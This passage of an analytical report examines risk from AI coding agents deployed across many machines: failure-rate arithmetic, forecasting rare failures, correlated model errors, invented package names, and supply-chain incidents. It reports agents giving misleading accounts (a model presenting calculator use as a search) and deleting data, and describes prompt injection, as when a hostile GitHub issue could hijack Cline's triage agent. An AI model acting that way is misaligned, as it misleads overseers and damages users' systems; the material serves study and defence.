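More than half of the catalog consists of disclosed weaknesses and demonstrations, almost none of which involved harm. Counting all 487 records equally would therefore mostly reflect what security researchers choose to study. Wang and colleagues found the same imbalance. In their collection, prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in practice.

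Demonstrations are useful as warnings, since an attacker can later exploit what a researcher has shown, but they don't show how many losses have occurred. The real incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without a report. Kumar and colleagues compare their registry to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, whose reports cannot be used to estimate how often problems occur. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

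The share of actual harm that involved no attacker differs between the two catalogs. It is 86% in Wang and colleagues' collection. In the registry it is 42%, or 34 of the 81 cases in which a generative AI system itself acted and someone was harmed. Part of the gap probably comes from the rules for inclusion. Wang and colleagues left out cases in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted, and they put ten attack campaigns into a separate group. The registry also covers earlier years. Accidents account for a large part of the known harm in both catalogs, but whether they account for most of it depends on which attacks are counted.

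## How does the number of machines change the risk?

An error that is rare on any one machine can happen every week across a million machines. Suppose each machine independently has a probability p of a severe failure in a given week. With N machines, the expected number of severe failures that week is Np.

The probability that one machine runs for the week without failing is 1 − p, so the probability that all N machines do is (1 − p)^N. The probability that at least one fails is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table uses a failure probability of one in a million.

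| Machines (N) | Expected failures (Np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |

If a million machines average one failure a week in total, about 37% of weeks have no failures, another 37% have exactly one, and the rest have two or more. The expected number of failures is a good approximation of the probability of at least one only when it is far below 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses this approximation in a footnote about a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk, and gives a probability of about 1 instead of the correct 63%.

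N can also count sessions or single commands, as long as p refers to the same unit. The choice matters because an agent may run hundreds of commands in a session. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on when to let agents act unattended, uses the example of a 0.5% failure rate per action. Over 1,000 actions, that rate gives five expected failures and a 99.3% chance of at least one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers a much larger scale, with a billion people running agents continuously, where even one-in-a-billion odds can produce many failures.

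### Machines with more to lose

Failures also differ in severity. If machine i fails with probability pᵢ and a failure there causes a loss of Lᵢ, the expected loss is the sum of pᵢLᵢ over all machines.

Suppose a million machines each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. On 999,000 of them, a failure costs $1,000 in lost work (the costs in this example are invented). The other 1,000 belong to system administrators, and a failure there costs $5 million because the agent can reach the company's cloud storage. The ordinary machines have about 100 expected failures, with a total cost of about $100,000. The administrators' machines have only 0.1 expected failures, but their expected cost is $500,000, five-sixths of the total.

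In about 90% of periods no administrator's machine fails, and the loss stays near $100,000. An estimate based on a typical period would therefore be about a sixth of the true average loss.

### A million coding sessions

Tang and colleagues found 11 cases of hard-to-reverse damage in 20,574 everyday sessions, or about one in 1,900. With that rate, the formula gives about 530 cases in a million similar sessions.

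This figure illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast. It is based on only eleven events, which would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about 270 to 960 per million if the sessions were independent. The true range is wider because problems clustered. After a session in which the developer had to correct the agent, the next session in the same project had a 52% chance of needing correction too, compared with 34% after a session without a correction.

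Labeling errors could affect the estimate more than chance does. If the language model that rated the 16,118 episodes had wrongly marked 0.5% of them as minor, about 80 more episodes would be severe, and the estimate would rise from 530 to roughly 4,500 per million. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which projects test results to large numbers of queries in the same way, similarly found that the tested models compared differently with one another when the definition of failure included missing refusals and gibberish as well as harmful replies.

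The sessions also differ from those of most users. Tang and colleagues warn that the sessions overrepresent early adopters and include few private company projects. These developers were watching their agents, which probably kept the rate down. The overall rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so an estimate from the whole period may be too high for current agents. Nobody has measured how far these differences offset each other.

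### What a clean test can rule out

If testers run n independent trials before release and see no failure, the true failure rate may still be above zero, because a model that fails with probability p passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Any higher failure rate would cause at least one failure in n trials at least 95% of the time, so 3/n is a 95% upper bound.

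Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for judging reports of zero complications, if the reports cover more than 30 patients.

If an agent completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would still allow about 300 failures in a million uses. The real number may be far lower or even zero, but the test cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million uses would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

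A short test can't rule out a high failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* criticizes the practice of trusting an agent after ten approved actions in a row, because an agent that fails a quarter of the time has a reasonable chance of passing. After ten trials with no failures, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 26%. A run of approvals may also reflect the reviewer instead of the agent, if the reviewer rejected the bad actions and the count restarted after each rejection.

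The formula also requires trials that are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one task 10,000 times shows how reliably an agent does that task, but little about how it does on others. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined cases in which AI developers had reported zero or almost zero failures. OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts. Neither count can serve directly as n in the rule of three, and a reported 0% failure rate without any count of trials supports no bound on the true rate.

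A test that finds no failures is still informative when the failure is common. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such a result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. For a rate of 1%, 458 prompts without a failure shift the odds tenfold toward the lower rate. For a rate of 14 in a million, even 100,000 prompts without a failure shift them only twofold. On a million machines, such a test could barely distinguish an expected 14 failures from an expected 7.

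Kaur points out that testers can learn more from better trials than from more trials. Suppose a stress test makes an unsafe model fail 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents work in a similar way, but predicting the number of failures also requires knowing how often users encounter each hazard.

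### Forecasting from small tests

Testers can measure how close a model came to failing even when it didn't fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used such near misses to predict risks at much larger numbers of queries than were tested. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can sometimes produce a safe answer and sometimes a harmful one. For each test query, the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be tiny but is rarely zero.

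The forecast extends the pattern among the riskiest queries. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing harm, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1 in 100 chance. Looking at queries ten times rarer has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from four to two. If the pattern holds, the riskiest 1 in 10,000 will have at least a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. A deployment of 100,000 queries would probably include one with a risk that high, but a test of 1,000 queries probably would not.

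Jones and colleagues express the pattern as a straight line. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They fit the line to the ten highest test scores and extend it. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, predicts that for many distributions this plot is approximately straight at the highest scores.

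Tests of the method used versions of Claude that Anthropic has since replaced, and mainly covered requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the correct probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

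They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output, which is given by the earlier formula with a different probability for each query: 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20. If a failure rate were off by that much, a company expecting 100 failures on its customers' machines could actually have 5 or 2,000.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and that the line stays straight beyond the test data. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to query volumes about 1,000 times larger than the test. One query from each of OpenAI's 35 million weekly agent users would be 35,000 times as many as a test of 1,000 queries. The experiments also covered answers to questions, not commands run on real machines.

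Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a model's reply to real user prompts marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, a forecast from 250 prompts to about 2,000, only eight times as many, was too low by a factor of around 60.

Their explanation is that a small test can miss an entire kind of input. In another experiment, every prompt tried to extract a secret password, but only 0.32% were of an especially dangerous kind, with endings optimized against the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a test of 891 usually contained at least one. The line through the milder prompts did not predict how badly the model would handle the dangerous ones. The same could easily happen with agents. If no test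 project shares its database with a live website, near misses in those projects will reveal little about the risk in a project that does.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that the pattern in common inputs holds more reliably for rare ones. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment but only about 3 on the toxic prompts, where they changed the model as little as possible. They trained models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind leading agents, and only on kinds of input they could sample in advance.

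In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to measure tiny probabilities with fewer samples. They alter a model to produce harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and reduce each answer's weight in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than questioning the original model repeatedly. The method fails if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, a problem they call under-coverage.

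Angell and colleagues also found that an innocent rewording of a question could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. They then used 30% of their reworded questions to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. This test was fairly easy because versions of the same question could appear in both groups, and the second group was only about twice as large as the first.

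Developers with records of real use can predict a new model's behavior more directly, by replaying past conversations and having the new model write the next reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of bad behavior, then compared the predictions with the real rates after its release. Across several releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

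The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The team predicted that the model would misuse a web browser as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service, and they expect to reduce those differences. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model was about as accurate overall, but the simulation was better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by at least half.

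Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team therefore used 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees using Codex, and had another model simulate the results of commands, with access to a copy of the original code. When an AI judge compared a real session with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

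Replaying more conversations reveals rarer behavior, but OpenAI says its experiments can only detect behavior that occurs at least once in about 200,000 messages. A behavior slightly rarer than that would still occur about five times in a million messages.

### When failures are not independent

So far, we have assumed that machines fail independently. Suppose instead that a million machines run the same model with the same settings, so that one machine's failure makes another's more likely. Each machine still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, so the expected number harmed is still 100, but the actual number can vary more widely around that average.

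If the faults are independent, the standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 10, so the number harmed will nearly always be between 70 and 130. A company can plan for that by employing enough support staff to restore about 100 customers' files. The total becomes proportionally more predictable as the number of machines grows, which is also why insurers prefer many small, unrelated risks.

At the opposite extreme, a single fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming all one million machines and otherwise harms none. The average is still 100 damaged machines, but the standard deviation is now about 10,000, so a plan based on that average would be useless.

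Many shared faults probably fall between these extremes, because a fault present on every machine may do damage only under certain conditions. The middle row of the table shows a case in which a new version has a 1% chance of containing a fault that harms one machine in 100.

| Source of harm | Average harmed | What usually happens | What can happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent faults | 100 | About 100 machines harmed | Rarely more than 130 |
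| Shared fault that harms 1 machine in 100 | 100 | None harmed, in 99% of releases | About 10,000 harmed |
| Shared fault that harms every machine | 100 | None harmed, in 99.99% of releases | All 1 million harmed |

When many machines run the same output, harm is less frequent than if each ran a different one, but much larger when it occurs. Even programs that different coding agents wrote for the same task do not fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) counted 429 test cases in which such programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

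A record without failures is also weaker evidence when machines share faults. If a million identical machines install an update and none fails, that counts as one successful trial rather than a million for any fault that would have affected all of them at once. After one success, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of such a failure is 95%.

Testing before release should catch the simplest shared faults, because an update that harms every machine will also harm the test machine. The remaining faults tend to depend on something the test lacked, such as a particular date, an unusual folder layout or a reply from an outside service that changes after release.

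### More machines reveal a fault sooner

Running more machines also reveals faults sooner. If each machine fails once in 10 million hours on average, 1,000 machines will take about 10,000 hours, or 14 months, to produce the first failure, while a million machines will take about 10 hours. If the company then repairs the fault on every machine at once, the failure will have harmed one user in a million instead of one in a thousand.

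Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, turned this idea into a bound for ordinary software. Suppose a fault causes failures at a rate λ, and the developer removes it as soon as it causes one. The fault survives a usage time t with probability e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is λe^(−λt). This is small for frequent faults, which the developer has probably already removed, and for very rare ones, which seldom cause failures. It is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). A program that starts with F faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most F/(et) after time t.

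After N machines have each run for T hours, the total usage time t is NT, so each machine fails at a rate of at most F/(eNT). Multiplying by N gives a maximum rate of F/(eT) for all the machines together, which doesn't depend on N. A program that started with 100 faults would cause at most about one failure a day in total after 1,000 hours on each machine, whether it ran on a thousand machines or a million.

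This result depends on immediate repair. If developers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a fault, the bound becomes d times higher. Bishop and Bloomfield think their assumptions best suit simple, mass-produced software with easily corrected faults. The assumptions fit language models less well, because there may be no single line of code to correct and retraining can change other behavior. Attackers also look for new inputs, whereas the theory assumes that the mix of inputs is stable over the long run.

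In practice, repairs take time, so the number of machines matters again. In the next table, the company notices the first failure at once and takes five hours to fix every machine. The last two columns give the expected number harmed by the end of those five hours.

| Failure rate per machine | 1,000 machines | 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million hours | 1 | 1.5 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1.5 | About 500 |
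| Once in 10 hours | About 390 | About 390,000 |

For the rarest fault, early discovery almost cancels out the effect of having more machines. The most frequent fault appears within a fraction of a second when a million machines are running, but 39% of them still fail during the five hours of repair. If every machine fails at the same moment, for example on a particular date, even an instant repair after the fault appears can't prevent the failures.

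The calculation also holds only if someone recognizes the first failure. People notice a deleted database quickly, but the developer whose agent chose an overpriced cloud database noticed only after six months. If an agent made that mistake for 1,000 out of a million users, at an extra $300 a month each, they would lose a total of $1.8 million over the six months before anyone noticed.

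## Why would many machines fail in the same way?

In engineering, a *common-cause failure* occurs when one shared fault makes many machines fail. Machines that run agents can fail this way because they may use the same model, use the same harness with its default settings, or run the same output when a model gives many users the same answer.

A model has the same tendencies on every machine that uses it. For example, Wang and colleagues tested five models on reconstructed incidents, and the models often repeated mistakes that other agents had made in practice.

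A default setting affects everyone who never changes it. The shared database behind Lemkin's loss also put other Replit customers with the same setup at risk until the company separated the databases. Shared defaults may matter more than shared models, since Wang and colleagues found that an agent's situation explained far more of the variation in harm than the choice of model did.

If a model puts the same flawed line into 10,000 programs, replacing the model does not remove the line from those programs.

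### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build on *packages*, ready-made bundles of code installed from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name a package that does not exist, and the install command usually fails. But almost anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that a model often invents. Every machine that later follows the model's suggestion will install that code. Because the install succeeds, an agent gets no error message that could lead it to look for another package.

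*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama et al., 2024), presented at USENIX Security in 2025, measured how often models invent package names. The team generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, using questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and tasks based on the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from install commands in the samples and also asked each model which packages its code and the task required. Of the 2.23 million names collected, 440,445 (19.7%) were missing from the package registries. The rate averaged 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

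To find out whether the errors were random, the team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. A model therefore repeats many of its invented names, so an attacker can predict them. Restricting the models to their more probable words did not reduce the error rate. This part of the study covered only four models and only Python, and it repeated each prompt exactly, whereas real users word their requests differently.

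Newer models still invent package names. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate no higher than two of the commercial models.

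Small models, which suit laptops and other modest hardware, invent packages much more often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Counting Python's built-in modules as invented packages would have raised the figure to 32.3%, so rates are comparable only between studies that count in the same way.

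Using a mix of models may give less protection than a count of different invented names suggests, because the count gives a rare name as much weight as a common one. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names each came from only one of their 16 models. In Churilov's data, all five models invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 different invented names but accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions, or 42%. Each model answered each prompt only once, so most of the repetition within a model came from different requests.

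An attacker who registered one of these shared names could reach users of all five models. Outsiders can't register all of the names, because some are in sections of npm reserved for an organization, and PyPI blocked many of the names on an earlier version of the list.

Attackers have made little use of the opportunity so far. Roughly six months after the models produced the 2,282 names, people had registered 25 of them, about 1%. At least one of these packages contained malware, but researchers and defenders also register such names, so some of the 25 may not have been attacks. Churilov also found that the models still suggested at least 23 names of malware packages that the registries had removed.

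Tianchu Chen of Xuanwu Lab, part of the Chinese company Tencent, tested whether anyone would install a package whose name a language model had invented. The lab registered a name that one widely used coding model often invented, and put no code in the package. The package had more than 500 downloads in 20 days, excluding those from servers that copy the whole registry. The count does not show how many downloads came from agents. Chen's article also promotes the lab's own protective tool.

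A user's mistake can also mislead many models at once. In one example from *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a request mentioned a package that did not exist, and 16 of 17 models responded as if it did. DeepSeek V3.2 gave an install command, configuration options and a security tip.

Checking names against the registry catches an invented name only until someone registers it. Spracklen and colleagues also retrained a DeepSeek model on answers without invented names. That cut its rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard programming test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Agents that look up packages before installing them, which Churilov did not test, may do better than any of these figures suggest.

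### Passwords and security flaws in generated code

Models often write a password or secret key directly into a program, where anyone who obtains the code can read it. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) lists this among the most common weaknesses in generated JavaScript, at 17.7%. It was also common in Python, often in code that connects to a database.

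In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) tested seven popular models in an experiment designed to imitate how developers use them. They found vulnerabilities in the code from all seven, and most of these vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity.

These findings show that models repeat some kinds of flaw, but not whether they repeat the same passwords. If a model has written the same example password into 10,000 programs and no one has changed it, an attacker who finds it once can get into all of them, instead of having to find a different password for each. To measure this risk, researchers would have to compare the passwords themselves across many users' programs.

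*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's security flaws are predictable. The researchers examined web applications written by six coding models. They could often predict an application's hidden flaws from the features any visitor can see, if they knew which model had written it. Their average success rate reached 86% even on a category of application they had excluded when learning the model's patterns. A company can also use this regularity for defense by checking first for the flaws its model usually produces.

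Models can also reintroduce flaws that developers have already fixed, by installing old versions of software components. Chen found that when the tested model built Python web applications, it almost always chose component versions from 2023 or earlier. In one experiment, the finished application contained a component with a known flaw that would have let outsiders steal data from the application's database. The component's developers had already fixed the flaw in a later version.

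### Mistakes that different models share

If different models erred independently, a company could prevent many common-cause failures by buying from several vendors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models err independently, using three datasets. The first two contained multiple-choice answers, from 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions.

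For the multiple-choice questions, Kim and colleagues measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Including questions that both models answered correctly would have made two good models appear similar simply because both were usually right.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, if models guessed at random | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 33% | 60% |
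| Hugging Face | 13% | 42% |

Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face after adjusting for other factors. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that pattern continues, changing vendors may offer less protection as models improve.

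Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers may come from the questions. The random baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the result, because two models that both gave the correct answer would count as sharing an error. But a company with two vendors is no safer if both models fail because the task is misleading.

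Programs written by language models also tend to fail the same tests more often than chance would predict. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should share F₁F₂/T failures on average. For example, two programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures. The share of pairs with significantly more failures in common than this formula predicts was 66% on ordinary inputs and 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed.

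The team then let several programs vote on each answer. With five programs, the share of problems solved completely rose from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved 24% of the possible improvement. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference.

Groups of five programs from one model nevertheless solved more problems in total (94%) than mixed groups did (91%). This is probably because strong models wrote more of the programs that passed an initial check, so they made up more of the single-model groups. A company that adds a weaker model for variety may therefore have more failures overall.

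Changing the harness does not remove shared mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* compared 48 programs from five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code, and found almost four times as many joint failures as expected by chance. In 158 pairs of programs from different harnesses, both programs failed at least once in a million tests. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

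The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for some triangles a smaller circle is enough to contain them. Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests, but it could not help when two of the three had made the same mistake.

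The researchers copied an experiment from 1986, in which 27 human programmers worked separately on the same task and their programs also failed together more often than chance predicts. People share textbooks, habits and unclear instructions too. Neither experiment measured whether agents resemble one another more than human programmers do, so how much common-cause failure the switch to agents adds is uncertain.

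Using several vendors therefore helps only in part. It protects best against errors peculiar to one model, such as rare invented package names, and least against mistakes that almost any model is likely to make on a given task. Each machine in a company's fleet also normally acts on its own agent's output rather than on a vote across machines, so a mix of models limits how many machines make a particular mistake but doesn't stop any one of them from making it.

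### The monoculture argument

Security specialists had a similar debate about operating systems two decades ago. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to US consumers in 2002. An attack that worked on one computer would therefore work on nearly all of them. Each infected computer could then attack others, in what they called a cascade failure. Two programs, Slammer and Nimda, had recently spread this way.

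Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but if both computers have the same flaw, the same attack disables both. The group therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry. The trade association that published the report had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust trial, but the introduction attributed the report's views to its seven writers alone.

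Critics replied that uniformity has security benefits and also lowers costs. In *Monoculture* (2003), a printed exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardize their aircraft to save money on purchases and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet. Computers that run the same software can still have different defenses, such as firewalls and antivirus programs.

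IT World Canada reported another reply, that a company with a single vendor can install security updates more easily and has less to teach its staff. Geer answered that some people will always fail to update, and that their infected machines can cause trouble for everyone else. The Slammer worm is evidence for both sides, because one update would have protected all the vulnerable computers, but many owners had not installed it in the six months it had been available.

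In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, Schneier (2010) criticized the argument he had helped to write. Computers with the same operating system still differ in their networks, settings and updates, and the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible targets. Diversity also requires more expertise, and Schneier considered one system secured by experts much safer than two run by less skilled staff. Using two systems also adds very little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties in traditional South American farming, and an attacker can look for flaws in either system.

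### How far the argument fits agents

The basic concern about identical machines applies to agents, because agents that run the same model share its tendencies. Adding a second copy of the model for redundancy also provides only a weak check on the first, as the small benefit of voting within one model suggests.

The term "cascade failure" fits ordinary errors less well, because each machine fails separately when a similar situation arises. An infected computer in 2003 attacked others, but an agent that deletes the wrong folder doesn't cause the agent on the next laptop to do the same. Attacks through shared files and updates are different, and the next section covers them.

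The case for uniformity is stronger for hosted models than it was for Windows, because the provider can replace a model for every customer without waiting for anyone to install an update. Geer's objection about people who never update still applies to downloaded copies of open-weight models and to code that a model has already written. Even if a provider trains its model to stop suggesting a malicious package, programs that include the package will keep installing it until someone edits them.

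Schneier's point that machines differ applies only in part. Differences in permissions and backups limit the damage from a shared mistake, and some projects don't contain the hazard at all. But the firewalls and antivirus programs that stopped many worms are less useful against an agent, because the user has deliberately installed it and given it access. Schneier gave a figure for the Storm worm, but there is no comparable figure for the share of agents that would repeat a given mistake in real use.

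Under a 50% limit, a company could divide its machines equally between two agents. If the agents had equally frequent but unrelated faults, a shared failure would affect half as many machines but happen about twice as often, so the average loss would stay the same and the worst case would be smaller. But the company would have to configure and monitor two harnesses, and a badly configured second one could cancel the benefit.

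The studies cited here do not show whether that trade is worthwhile. They cover multiple-choice answers, résumé ratings, package names and short programs, and none compares a fleet that runs one agent with a fleet that runs several. Such a comparison would need to run both fleets on the same real projects and record the commands the agents ran and the damage they did.

It would also need to find out which model each product uses, since products from different brands can use the same one. On Helm, Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public statement that the two were related.

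## How can one tampered file or update reach many machines?

An attacker can harm many machines at once by altering something they all use, whereas an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake damages only what that agent can reach. The attacker can alter material that agents read, such as documents, code repositories, web pages and replies from online services, or software that people or agents install, such as extensions, plugins and updates.

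Planted text does harm only if an agent reads it, the model treats it as an instruction, and the harness and the machine's permissions allow the resulting action. If N agents could come across the text, a share r of them read it, and a share s of those readers carry out the harmful action, the expected number of machines harmed is Nrs. For example, if 10% of 10,000 agents read the text and 5% of those carry out the action, 50 machines are harmed.

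Altered software is ordinary program code that runs with the user's permissions wherever someone installs it. It can do harm without misleading a model, so it affects nearly every installation unless the code has a fault or the machine blocks it. This may be why altered add-ons caused harm more often than planted instructions in the incidents that Wang and colleagues recreated.

Some add-ons combine the two routes. A *skill* is a bundle of written instructions and files that a user installs for a model to read. The security company AIR reports in *Plugin4Shell* that it took control of more than 26,000 agents by planting a malicious skill as an experiment.

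### Four events

The table separates the number of installations that could have received hostile code from the harm that followed.

| Event | Possible reach | Time available | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Users of one version of an extension with nearly 1 million installs | Not published | None, according to Amazon |
| Cline package, February 2026 | About 4,000 downloads | 8 hours | An unwanted program on users' machines |
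| Plugin flaw in four coding agents, September 2026 | "Millions" of agents, according to AIR | From May 2026 or earlier, with no fix for two of the agents by late September | None reported |
| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, October 2026 | At most 5,000 users | 11 hours | A login key left on machines and details sent to the attacker, number of machines not published |

#### The Amazon Q extension

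Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that programmers can add to the editor Visual Studio Code. On July 13, 2025, a hacker added data-wiping code, including a prompt, to the extension's public source code, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The hacker had obtained an access token with broader permissions than necessary. Amazon's release process then automatically included the change in version 1.84.0.

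AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' machines. Every copy contained the same error, so the attack failed everywhere. Without the error, the code could have run on as many machines.

The figure of nearly one million installs covers all versions of the extension. AWS does not say how many installs version 1.84.0 had or how long it was available. The company replaced the credentials, released a clean version and withdrew the altered one. It also asked customers to update, because withdrawing a version doesn't remove it from machines that already have it.

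#### The Cline package

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On February 17, 2026, an outsider used a compromised credential to publish an altered version of its command-line program on npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes a single change, which made the installer add OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent discussed earlier. Within about eight hours, the company had published a corrected version and revoked the credential.

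The download count comes from the security company StepSecurity, as quoted in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Some machines may have downloaded the package more than once, so the number of machines could be lower than the count. Microsoft independently observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which is evidence that the altered installer worked.

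Cline considers the harm low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. But OpenClaw has often needed security fixes, and users who don't know they have it won't update it. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately.

The weakness behind the event dated from December 2025, when Cline set up an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone can post on its GitHub page and allowed it to run shell commands. A hostile report could hijack the agent and give an outsider a way to reach the credentials for publishing new versions, which put thousands of other machines at risk. Cline calls this setup "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access."

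The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on January 1, but Cline did not act until Khan made it public on February 9. The company began removing the agent and replacing its credentials within 30 minutes, but it deleted the wrong npm credential, and the exposed one remained valid for eight more days. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active credentials. They now test that an old credential has stopped working. Each new version carries a cryptographic record of the source code and the build that produced it.

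#### The plugin flaw shared by four agents

A marketplace can *pin* a plugin by recording the identifier of one reviewed version. The agent should then install only that version. In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's code repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

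AIR described a weakness that an attacker could use, and its "millions" refers to vulnerable agents, not agents that received hostile code. AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) points out that an attacker would first have needed control of a plugin's repository, for example through a stolen maintainer account.

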